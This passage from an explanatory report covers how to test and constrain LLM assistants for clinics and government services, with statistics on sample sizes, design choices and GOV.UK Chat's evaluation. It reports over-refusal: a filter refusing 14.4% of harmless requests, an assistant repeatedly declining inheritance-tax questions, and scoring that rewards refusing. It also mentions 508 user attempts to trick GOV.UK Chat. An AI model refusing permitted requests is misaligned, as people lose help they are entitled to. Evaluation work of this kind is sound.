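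The team has to choose the row in advance. If it starts with 3,000 tests, finds one failure and extends the test to 4,750, it has given itself two chances to pass. Other methods allow repeated looks at the results, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that they require only modestly more tests. The team also can't fix the failures it found and still count the earlier passes, because the fixes changed the system.

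Testing alone is impractical for rarer failures. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure, according to the same paper. Its remedy is to prove mathematically that most of a program's behaviour is correct and test only the rest. If checked rules handle 90% of questions and cannot fail on them, an overall failure limit of one in 1,000 becomes a limit of one in 100 on the remaining 10%, and 300 tests on those questions without a failure are enough. This is a strong practical reason to give the model less to do, although nobody can prove that a script's wording suits everyone who reads it.

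A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence when the failure is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produced no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so an organisation undecided between those rates would still be undecided after the test. For harms too rare to assess with any practical number of prompts, Kaur wants developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

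### When tests are not independent

The rule of three requires independent tests, and replies to the same person are not independent. In the Woebot trial, none of the 2,207 generated replies broke the rules, so by the rule of three the true rate of violations could be as high as 0.14%. But those replies went to only 81 people, about 27 each. Campellone and colleagues found four replies that were undesired without breaking a rule, and three came from a single session, in which a user wrote in Spanish and the app replied in Spanish. Since one person's way of writing can trigger a problem three times, 27 problem-free replies to another person should not be counted as 27 independent tests.

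Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1). Here n̄ is the average number of replies per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Applying the rule of three to that is only an approximation, but it conveys the scale of the problem:

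| Similarity within a user (ρ) | Effective number of tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 609 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 156 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

A trial with no failures tells us little about which row is right, because ρ can only be estimated from data in which outcomes vary. The last row is the safest to use and the most relevant to users. It implies that up to 3.7% of people might get at least one reply that breaks the rules, even though none did in the trial.

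A team that writes 300 test questions and asks each one ten times has 3,000 answers, but it may have little more evidence than 300 answers would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when results within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. Rewording each question in ten ways helps somewhat, though all ten versions may still depend on the same page of guidance. Repeating a question is still useful for measuring how much the assistant's answers vary.

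### Showing that the new assistant is no worse

The organisation may care less about an absolute limit on errors than about whether the new assistant makes more of them than the old service. It can test this with a non-inferiority test, for which it first sets a margin, the largest increase in errors it would accept. The new assistant passes if the data rule out an increase as large as the margin.

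Finding no significant difference between the two systems is not enough to approve the new assistant. A test with ten questions per system will hardly ever find a significant difference, so under that standard, less testing would lead to more approvals. In a non-inferiority test, an assistant tested on a small sample will probably fail, because the range of uncertainty will be wide enough to extend past the margin.

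Suppose the current service is wrong 5% of the time and the organisation accepts a margin of two percentage points. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of approving an assistant whose error rate is really 7%, and at least an 80% chance of approving one that is just as good as the current service. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the margin is m, the number of questions for each system is approximately:

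n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (m − (p₂ − p₁))²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. With both error rates at 5%, this gives about 1,860 questions per system. If the old service gets 93 wrong and the new assistant gets 100 wrong, the error rate rises by 0.4 points and the data are compatible with an increase of up to 1.8 points, so the new assistant passes. If it gets 110 wrong, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.4 points, and it fails.

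The number of questions needed changes sharply with the new assistant's true error rate:

| True error rate of the new assistant | Questions per system |
|---|---|
| 4% | 750 |
| 5% | 1,860 |
| 6% | 8,200 |

An organisation that expects a slightly worse assistant, and would accept it for better coverage, must therefore run by far the largest test. Halving the margin to one point would also raise the 1,860 to about 7,500. Putting the same questions to both systems can reduce these numbers, because both tend to fail on the same hard questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, lets users include this overlap when they calculate a sample size for detecting a difference.

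No statistical method determines the margin, and in practice people choose it partly for convenience. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, a trial in Swedish intensive care units of doing fewer routine tests, uses a margin of three percentage points for deaths. According to its protocol, an effect that large is implausible, but a margin of one or two points would need a trial several times larger. The protocol for *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, which tests a ChatGPT-based assistant that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy, allows a ten-point difference in risk. A margin that wide might be tolerable for colonoscopy preparation, because a patient who prepares badly usually needs only a second appointment, but it would be far too wide for insulin doses.

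The way an organisation expresses the margin can make it look larger or smaller. On a 5% baseline error rate, a margin of two percentage points is a 40% increase in errors, or 20 more wrong answers per 1,000. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* recommends fixing the margin on one scale but reporting results on both, and translating them into numbers of people. The last step is particularly useful for a busy service. The Canada Revenue Agency's generative chatbot took more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). At that volume, a two-point margin would allow about 13,000 extra wrong answers.

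These tests count wrong answers, but not every wrong answer causes harm. Measuring harm directly takes even more people. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial in which clinicians treated 9,691 patients with or without help from an LLM. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. This suggests that the LLM didn't cause a large increase in harm, but the clinicians could ignore its advice. Few organisations could afford a trial of that size for a chatbot.

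### Should "no worse than now" be enough?

The case for judging a new assistant against the current service is that people will keep using the current service if the assistant is rejected. Suppose the current service makes three grave errors per 10,000 questions and the new assistant would make two. An organisation with a fixed limit of one would leave its users with the more dangerous service, and would hold software to a standard that its staff have never met.

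But a bad baseline sets a very low standard. If agents get 17% of general questions about individual taxes right, an assistant that gets 20% right is an improvement, but nobody should launch it. According to CJME, Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, said Charlie's score of one in three was slightly better than that of agents on personal taxes, and she took this as a sign of how much room there was for improvement. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises people complete and accurate information, and that promise still applies when the phone service is poor.

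A weak baseline may also be a sign of problems in the organisation that would affect the new assistant. In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), AI experts call it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggle to give accurate answers. Their concern is reasonable, because the model may answer from the same guidance that confuses agents, and evaluators who miss agents' mistakes may also miss the model's.

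Relative standards can also loosen over time. If each replacement may be two percentage points worse than the one before, an error rate of 5% can become 11% after three replacements, even though each one passed its test. Comparing each new version with the original baseline prevents this.

Fairness aside, a fixed limit is more practical for rare errors because it takes far fewer questions to test. If the current service makes three grave errors per 10,000 questions, showing that a new assistant makes no more than one extra per 10,000 would take about 470,000 questions per system. Showing that it makes fewer than three per 10,000 takes about 10,000 questions answered without a grave error. Both require a lot of testing, but only the second is feasible for an ordinary organisation, and only if the assistant's true error rate is well below the limit.

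The better policy is to use the relative standard for minor and serious errors and the fixed limit for grave ones. Averages make sense for mistakes that people can recover from. A user who gets a slightly smaller refund because of one wrong answer may still benefit from the many questions that the old script could not handle. Faster answers for other people do not compensate a patient for a dangerous dose. If the current service also breaks the fixed limit, the organisation should not use the limit as a reason to keep it. It should choose whichever service makes fewer grave errors, and keep improving both the guidance and the assistant until one of them meets the limit.

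An organisation that cannot run enough tests to show that the model stays under the limit can still use it for some questions. It can identify the questions where a grave error is possible, such as those about doses or final deadlines, and send them to a checked script or a person.

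## Choosing how much the model may write

An organisation that sends its most dangerous questions to a checked script must still decide how much the model may write when answering every other kind of question. The five common designs range from letting the model write nothing to letting it write everything.

Adding some detail to the insulin question shows how they differ. The man takes 14 units of long-acting insulin, and his last three morning readings were above target. But on Tuesday night his glucose fell to 62. The clinic's rule, invented for this example, is to add two units after three high mornings, but never within a week of a reading below 70. A patient who has had a reading that low in the past week should stay on the same dose and call the nurse. The man's message doesn't mention Tuesday's low reading: "190 again this morning. Can I take more insulin?"

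### Choosing among approved answers

In the most restrictive design, staff write and approve a set of answers, and the model only chooses which one to show. The software searches the set for likely candidates and gives them to the model with the user's message. The model returns the number of one candidate or of a "none of these" option, and the software displays the approved text word for word. This rules out invented facts and dropped warnings, because the user never sees anything the model wrote.

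The man would get the clinic's standard text on high morning readings, including the warning about recent lows. He would have to work out for himself that the warning applies to him.

The main remaining error is a wrong match, especially when the set contains no suitable answer and the model picks the closest one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 of 5,314 items, replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case. Six LLMs picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those items.

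A clinic with 50 clearly different answers should get better results than Demir did, because the legal options resembled one another and Demir ran the LLMs, several of them small and cheap, with little or no step-by-step reasoning. But the result shows that offering a "none of these" option is not enough on its own.

Demir also tested decision models, which appeared in September 2026 and return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a statement in 30% of the items where none was correct. It also rejected every statement in 26% of the items that had a correct one, whereas no LLM did so in more than 8%.

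Requiring two models to agree worked better. When Demir accepted the choice of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model made the same choice, wrong picks fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, and the number of correct answers barely changed. The second model added about 1% to the cost of running the first. The larger drawback was the extra human time, because the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

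This design is best for common questions where the exact wording matters, such as what to do during an asthma attack. It is a poor choice when the answer depends on the user's own figures.

### Letting rules work out the answer

A less restrictive design uses the model to interpret the request, while rules and a database produce the result and a template states it. CALM, the system that Bocklisch and colleagues developed at Rasa, works this way. For the insulin question, it would go through these steps:

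1. The LLM reads the conversation and issues two commands, one to start the "adjust dose" procedure and one to record the reading of 190.
2. The program checks the commands and starts the procedure, which a developer has written in advance.
3. The procedure asks how many units the man takes and whether he has had any low readings this week.
4. He types "14, and 62 on Tuesday night", and the LLM issues commands that record both facts.
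5. The rule blocks the increase, and a template tells him to stay on 14 units and call the nurse.

The model cannot choose a dose or skip the question about low readings, but it can still handle messages that an intent classifier would misclassify. If a bank customer corrects the amount of a transfer and asks for their balance in the same message, the model issues a separate command for each.

Bocklisch and colleagues built one banking assistant with CALM and another with intents, then tested both on 71 conversations. The CALM version passed 95.8% and the intent-based version 47.9%. They were testing their own company's product, and the developers could see the test conversations while building both versions. The tests also varied what users did more than how they phrased it, so they don't show how well CALM handles unusual wording.

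Rules are also more reliable at arithmetic than many models. The small language model that Tayal and colleagues trained for their salt assistant struggled to calculate salt values. They added rules to look up and calculate the values, and the measure of how often the system got every detail right improved by more than 20%.

The remaining errors come from misread facts and faulty rules. If the LLM records 14 units as 40, even a correct rule will produce a wrong answer. The assistant can catch many such mistakes by reading the facts back to the user before applying the rule: "You take 14 units, and your lowest reading this week was 62. Is that right?" A rule can also fail to cover a case, as happened with the scripts that failed silently in earlier examples.

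Buyers should check which optional features are switched on. In CALM, one such feature passes general questions to a document search and has an LLM write the answers from the results. Those answers carry all the risks of generated text.

This design is the best choice when staff can write down a rule that determines the answer from a few facts, as with doses, deadlines, eligibility for benefits and machine settings. The drawback is that somebody must write and maintain every procedure.

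### Sending risky questions elsewhere

A router sends risky questions to verified answers or a deliberate refusal, and lets a model answer the rest. Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGenChat*, describe a system of this kind and use it to build a chatbot about HIV. It handles a question as follows:

1. A small Llama model drafts an answer, drawing on the two most similar questions in a set of verified answers.
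2. The software estimates the question's risk on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.8, it ignores the draft and passes the question to a rule-based chatbot, which gives a verified answer or declines.
3. Until the rule-based chatbot has handled 15 questions, it answers everything.
4. After that, the software combines the model's confidence, its past record and the estimated risk into one score. If the score is not above 0.5, the rule-based chatbot answers.
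5. If a verified answer to the question exists, the draft must also resemble it closely enough. If none exists, the software accepts the draft.

Several of these steps are fragile. The software estimates risk from keywords, treating "medication" as a sign of high risk and "die" as a sign of unacceptable risk. A list that lacks "insulin" could let the man's question through, while "I could die of embarrassment" might trigger a refusal. The last step checks how closely the draft resembles a verified answer, which is a poor guide to truth, since "you can raise your dose" and "you cannot raise your dose" are almost the same sentence. When there is no verified answer, the software cannot run even that check. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword method is simple and that other researchers have found their measure of confidence unreliable.

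Aydin and colleagues' evaluation doesn't show whether the chatbot gives good answers. They ran Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects harmful content, on 47 questions and answers published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS. It classified 43 as harmless both with and without the official answer, and flagged three as harmful even with the official answer. One of its false alarms was about whether two people living with HIV can safely have unprotected sex only with each other, a question an HIV service should answer. Because all 47 answers came from a trusted source, the test could reveal false alarms but not failures to detect harm. They leave user testing for later.

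An organisation can measure a router's mistakes more directly by testing it on questions whose correct route is known. Suppose 5% of a clinic's questions are about doses and the router misses 2% of those. One in every 1,000 questions would then be a dosing question wrongly sent to the model. The clinic could lower this rate by sending every doubtful question to the verified answers.

A router makes sense when the risky topics are easy to recognise and most questions are harmless. The clinic could let a model explain how to store insulin pens and have the router send any question about doses to the rules.

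### Writing from retrieved passages

In a RAG system, the model writes the whole answer, using passages that a search has found. In a careful version, the model is told to cite a source for each statement. A second program then splits the answer into claims and checks whether the retrieved passages support each one. The degree to which the passages support the answer is called groundedness. If a claim is unsupported, the software can delete it, have the model try again, or decline to answer.

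Giving a model the right text reduces errors. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that every model tested made fewer false references to laws and court decisions when the prompt included the text of the law.

Commercial legal research tools show how many errors can remain. By 2024, their suppliers were advertising "hallucination-free" citations and promising to avoid made-up answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three of these tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without proper citations as incomplete.

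| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why an error rate means little without coverage. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave few complete answers. Its document collection was much smaller.

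Those products have since changed, but later tests do not show exactly how much the technology has improved, because they used different questions and scoring. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a test of about 200 questions. Three legal tools scored 79% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, and lawyers without AI scored 71%. The legal tools scored higher than ChatGPT for citing reliable sources, 76% to 70%. But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose tools Magesh and colleagues tested, did not take part.

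*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems on questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The best overall, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of answers about data protection and 8% of answers about the civil code. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, the figures were 23% and 34%. The worst system made unsupported claims in nearly half of its answers about data protection. An unsupported claim can still be true. Stronger models than GPT-5 are now available.

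Measuring unsupported content by claim or by answer gives very different figures. In the GPT-5 system's answers about data protection, 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but the average answer contained about 18 claims. A supplier could therefore describe the same system as "98.5% grounded" or as making an unsupported claim in one answer in five. The second figure is more useful because users act on whole answers.

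Automated checks can be unreliable. Das and colleagues also counted the answers with claims that the evidence directly contradicted. These should be a subset of the answers with unsupported claims, yet for one GPT-4 system they found contradicted claims in 18.3% of answers and unsupported claims in only 4.2%, so the two methods of checking evidently disagreed. *Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2023) reports that an automatic measure of factual accuracy gave a high score to the answer "Yes, No, Maybe", mainly because part of it was correct. Before relying on a checker, an organisation should compare the checker's results with experts' judgements on a sample of real answers.

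### Why a supported answer can still be wrong

Even a perfect groundedness check only compares the answer with the passages the search found, so a well-supported answer can still be wrong if those are the wrong passages. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It linked to a real case decided by another judge, probably because one of the parties was called William Luther.

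A source can also be out of date without appearing to be. In another answer, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that was still valid but described the older ruling that had set out the test. A program that only checked whether the cited case was still valid would have missed the error.

Omitted exceptions are even harder to detect. Suppose page 1 of the clinic's leaflet explains when to add two units, and page 3 says not to after a low reading. If the search returns only page 1, the assistant may tell the man to take 16 units. The leaflet supports that statement and the link goes to the right document, but the advice could make his glucose dangerously low overnight. The legal study would not have counted this kind of mistake, because Magesh and colleagues marked partly correct answers as correct.

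*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must not only exist but also support the claim for the relevant place and date, and have the necessary authority. A clinic can apply the same idea by labelling each leaflet with the type of insulin, the patients it covers and the date of its last review. The software can then exclude unsuitable leaflets before searching, and can always retrieve a rule with its exceptions.

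Filters can make matters worse if they remove only the evidence of a mistake. Magesh and colleagues noticed Westlaw's tool repeating points from overruled cases without citing them. They suspected the software was hiding citations to these cases but leaving the claims. If so, users would have no link to check the statements most likely to be wrong.

Links help only if people read the linked sources. Demir cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real source for a point it didn't support. Those filings often came from lawyers, whose job includes checking sources, and a patient reading on a phone is less likely to check.

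RAG is therefore most suitable when questions are too varied for prepared answers, the documents are in good order and users can recover from a mistake. For the man's insulin dose, the rule-based procedure is clearly safer.

### Free generation, with or without approval

With free generation, the model answers from its training, guided only by the organisation's instructions. It may omit any question about the man's recent lows, and it has no access to the clinic's own limits. Unless a person checks the answers, this design suits only tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as rewording a letter to make it friendlier.

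A person can instead approve each answer before the user sees it, as specialists did with Brisa's drafts. A nurse who opened the man's record might notice Tuesday's reading and correct the draft. If she saw only his message and a fluent reply, she would have to remember to ask. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that AI text will contain errors and focuses on showing the reviewer omissions and unsupported claims. Beside each draft, a clinic could show a short list of the facts that the patient has not yet given.

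The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot received about 9,800 questions a day in spring 2026. If staff spent two minutes approving each answer, they would need more than 300 hours a day. Approval is more practical for a small service, or for the few questions that a larger service's router holds for approval.

### Declining the least certain questions

In any of these designs, the assistant can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. To estimate how much this would reduce errors, an organisation can run the assistant on questions with known answers and rank its replies from most to least certain. It then calculates the error rate for the most certain 20% of replies, then the most certain 40%, and so on. A plot of these error rates against the share of questions answered is called a risk-coverage curve.

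In this invented example, an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong:

| Questions answered | Errors with useful confidence scores | Errors with useless scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (100%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 800 (80%) | 30 (3.8%) | 80 (10%) |
| 600 (60%) | 14 (2.3%) | 60 (10%) |
| 400 (40%) | 6 (1.5%) | 40 (10%) |

With useful confidence scores, declining the least certain 20% of questions removes 70 of the 100 errors, but also 130 correct answers. Declining another 20% removes only 16 more errors, along with 184 correct answers. The best stopping point depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal.

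If the confidence scores are useless, the assistant effectively declines questions at random. Refusing 200 questions then removes 20 errors along with 180 correct answers, and the remaining answers are no more reliable. The scores are worse than useless if the model is most confident when it is wrong, as it might be about an outdated rule that appears often in its training text.

Confidence scores can be badly calibrated or can rank replies in the wrong order, and bad calibration is much easier to fix. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. The assistant would then answer questions that it should decline under a 90% threshold, which is the value of k/(1 + k) when a wrong answer loses nine points (k = 9). If the scores still rank the replies in roughly the right order, the organisation can ignore their stated values and choose a cut-off from its own test results,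 but no cut-off will help much if the ranking is wrong.

Demir's experiment shows the benefit of adjusting a cut-off. One decision model, pplx-decider, originally recognised 43.5% of the items with no correct option and wrongly rejected all the options in 1.8% of the others. Lowering the cut-off raised these figures to 57.7% and 4.2%, which means the model recognised roughly 240 more items with no correct option and made fewer than 90 additional mistaken refusals.

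When a wrong citation was counted as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. To avoid overstating performance, Demir chose the cut-offs on 30% of the items and measured performance on the rest. An organisation should likewise choose its cut-offs on one set of questions and measure performance on another.

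Software can obtain a confidence score by using the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, prompting the model to rate its certainty, comparing repeated answers or consulting a second model. Aydin and colleagues cite research in which the first three worked poorly, so an organisation should draw the curve for its own assistant before relying on any of them.

### Checking answers against encoded rules

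An organisation can also check generated answers with formal logic. Staff turn a policy into precise rules, such as "if the lowest reading this week is below 70, the dose must not increase". Software then translates the question and the model's draft answer into the same logical form and tests whether they fit the rules. Amazon sells this service through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

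The logical test is exact, but the translation can contain errors. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that several language models do the translation, and recommends testing the rules and the translation separately. If the translation wrongly records the man's lowest reading as 162, the software can correctly prove that a dangerous answer follows the rules. If he never mentions Tuesday, there is no reading to test, so a careful system would ask for it before approving the draft.

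Some policies are also hard to encode. AWS warns that documents with nested conditions or contradictory statements may not convert cleanly into logic, and that the service supports only US English. Tax and benefits rules contain many nested conditions. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, a check can also fail because the models translate a message differently, because nothing in the message matches the rules, or because too many rules interact. In each case, the organisation still has to decide whether to show the answer. Logic also cannot settle matters of judgement, such as whether a claimant had a "good reason" for missing an appointment.

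If staff can write a rule that checks the man's dose, they can usually let the rule calculate it. Formal checks are more useful when an answer needs free-form explanation but contains a few critical facts, such as the deadline in a letter about an appeal. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses formal methods for conditions that a program can definitely decide and less exact checks for the remaining text.

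### What constraint costs

Stricter systems refuse more harmless requests. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model identifies the relevant facts and logical rules decide whether a reply breaks the policy. The filter cut unsafe replies on a standard test from 22.0% to 0.5%, while using another LLM as the judge cut them to 6.0%. But the filter also refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the LLM judge, a difference an organisation would miss if it measured only unsafe replies.

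Users may take declined questions elsewhere. In the risk-coverage example, the assistant would have been wrong on 70 of the 200 questions it declined, or 35%. If half of those users asked a general chatbot that was also wrong 35% of the time, about 35 of the 70 errors would still happen, but the organisation wouldn't see them in its records. If all of them did, declining would prevent no errors, and it would add errors if the chatbot were wrong more often than the assistant.

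Handing over to staff who are often wrong carries the same risk. A refusal is therefore much safer if it comes with something useful, such as the approved text on the subject or a direct line to a nurse who has time to answer.

The clinic can limit refusals by using different designs for different questions. It could have rules calculate doses, show approved text word for word for emergencies, and use RAG for questions about diet or travel. If the man asks how to keep his insulin cool on a flight, he gets a helpful answer from the leaflets. If he asks about his dose, the assistant has to find out about Tuesday night before it answers.

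## Testing the answers before launch

The clinic's assistant should ask about low readings before it discusses a dose. Someone has to test whether it does by asking it questions and grading its answers, preferably before any patient relies on it.

GOV.UK Chat is a useful case because the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has described its tests in some detail. GDS says that 90% of the assistant's answers are accurate. The meaning of that figure depends on which questions people asked, what counted as accurate, and who or what marked the answers.

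### From prototype to launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes five phases of testing, the first three inside government. Civil servants tried to provoke bad answers (red teaming), and experts marked the system's answers. A dozen users then tried it before GDS invited 1,000. Nearly 70% of the 157 people in a follow-up survey found the responses useful. The experts were less satisfied, as accuracy fell short of what GDS wants for GOV.UK. In a few cases, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions, the system stated false information as fact.

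Two public pilots followed, one on the GOV.UK website and one in the government's phone app.

| Test | People | Questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given | GPT-3.5 |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) correctly reports that the tests covered more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. However, 90% of the questions went to the website version, which initially used another company's model. The app version, which is closest to what the public now uses, received 2,670 questions, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within the app's scope.

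*Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions and took 10.7 seconds on average, slower than GDS would like. GDS opened it to all app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reports that performance matched the recent pilot.

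The rise to 90% is encouraging, but it's hard to say what caused it. GDS changed the model, the search, the instructions and the safety filters. The users changed too. The website pilot started from links on 30 business support pages, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, while people in the app ask mostly about tax, driving and benefits. If business questions are harder, some of the improvement came from easier questions.

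The starting accuracy is also uncertain. In November 2024 the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that answers in the first user test had been accurate 80% of the time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 76% and 80% figures may come from different samples or marking rules. An organisation can avoid this problem when measuring progress by having the same people mark the old and new versions' answers to the same questions.

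### Choosing the questions

The best test questions are ones that people have already asked. An organisation can take some from its scripted assistant's logs, but people who expect a script tend to type keywords or press buttons, so it should also add questions from phone calls, emails and its website's search box.

Real messages are often messy, as readers' comments under GDS's own blog posts show. One person wanted to know whose photo to attach to a citizenship form, the applicant's or the referees'. Another began "I want pay for council tax bill", described an earlier phone call and stopped without asking anything. The guidance answers the first question somewhere, but it can't settle the second message, which concerns one person's bill, so a good reply would say that and explain whom to contact. Both messages belong in a test with their spelling and grammar untouched, because tidy questions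 can make an assistant look better than it is. The salt assistant did well on conversations that its developers had generated and much worse with hospital patients.

A random sample of real questions will contain few of the dangerous ones, so the organisation needs a second set of rare cases with grave consequences. Staff who deal with complaints, appeals and emergencies can supply these. The two sets need separate scores. If an assistant gets 95% of 500 random questions right and 80% of 500 dangerous ones, the first figure estimates its overall accuracy and the second shows its accuracy when mistakes matter most. The combined score of 87.5% measures neither, because dangerous questions make up half of the test but only a small share of real use.

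People who don't know about an exception won't ask about it, so the test should include questions that don't mention it. A writer for Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The reply covered the basics, including the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the deadline for registering. It did not say that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and it left out new reporting rules for landlords earning more than £50,000. When the writer asked about those rules directly, the reply was detailed and included the thresholds and dates. A tester who knows the subject will naturally ask about such rules directly, which a new landlord wouldn't know to do.

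The test should also include questions that the assistant may wrongly refuse. The same writer asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax and never got an answer. GDS designed the assistant not to give advice, so the refusals may have been deliberate, but a person could reasonably expect at least a summary of the published rules. If the marking scheme has no category for unnecessary refusals, an assistant can improve its score by refusing more.

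Hostile questions need a separate test. Users of the two pilots made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS says its safeguards stopped them all. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of similar attempts might still succeed. Stopping these attempts also doesn't show how well the assistant answers an honest question about a pension.

### Marking an answer

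An expert should write down what a good answer to each question must contain before anyone sees the assistant's reply, as ISD's researchers did for their questions about voting.

A question from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes in Britain, shows what such a list might look like. In May 2026 the group put a series of common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat, which it reports in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). One came from an imaginary pensioner with a pension of £33,000 who asked whether they had to "give you back my heating payment". The government claws back the winter fuel payment from people whose total taxable income is above £35,000. An expert might require three things:

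- The charge depends on total taxable income, not only on the pension.
- The limit is £35,000.
- Someone with no income besides this pension can keep the payment.

GOV.UK Chat began with a confident no. Further down, it suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance. A marker who can only choose between right and wrong would struggle with this answer. Four separate marks make the problem clear:

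| Mark | What the marker checks | The heating payment answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether each statement is true for this person | The opening may be false if they have other income |
| Completeness | Whether every required element is present and clear | The threshold appears, but only after a flat "no" |
| Groundedness | Whether the retrieved pages support each statement | The guidance supports a conditional "no", not a flat one |
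| Harm | What could happen to someone who acts on the answer | An unexpected bill |

Another of LITRG's questions was about someone giving a house to their sister. The assistant said that no capital gains tax would arise. A gift like this generally counts as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax, possibly a lot. The two answers would look equally bad under a single pass mark, but separate marks would show that the second is clearly worse, because its main statement is misleading and no later sentence corrects it.

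The marking rules must also specify whether a caveat lower down can make up for a misleading first line. LITRG worries that people will read the first line and stop. GDS is considering showing the start of each answer while the model is still writing the rest, which would make this more likely. Users liked the early display in testing, but it would mean redesigning some of the safety checks.

Two experts should mark a sample of answers without seeing each other's marks. Where they disagree, the marking rule is probably unclear. For example, Which? asked GOV.UK Chat whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, and it said no. This is correct, because tax starts on the next penny, but Which? thought the answer could mislead. Two careful markers might disagree about whether to pass it.

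On subjects where the rules change often, testers may also need to mark whether an answer is up to date. Full Fact does this in its daily tests of chatbots, marking timeliness separately from factuality so that outdated answers can be told apart from other errors.

### What "90% accurate" means

GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. It says the answers that fail often address only part of the question, so it would be unfair to treat all of the 10% that fail as false.

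"Often" leaves the proportion unclear, though. Out of every ten failed answers, nine might be incomplete and one false, or six incomplete and four false. The missing part of an incomplete answer could be a phone number or an exception that reverses the answer.

GDS probably has figures that would settle this, because its developers worked with six criteria, as Government Digital Service explains:

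- groundedness
- relevance and answer rate, including how the assistant handles questions outside its scope
- factual accuracy, checked against GOV.UK
- factual completeness
- reliability, meaning consistent performance and answers
- reputational safety, meaning a low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

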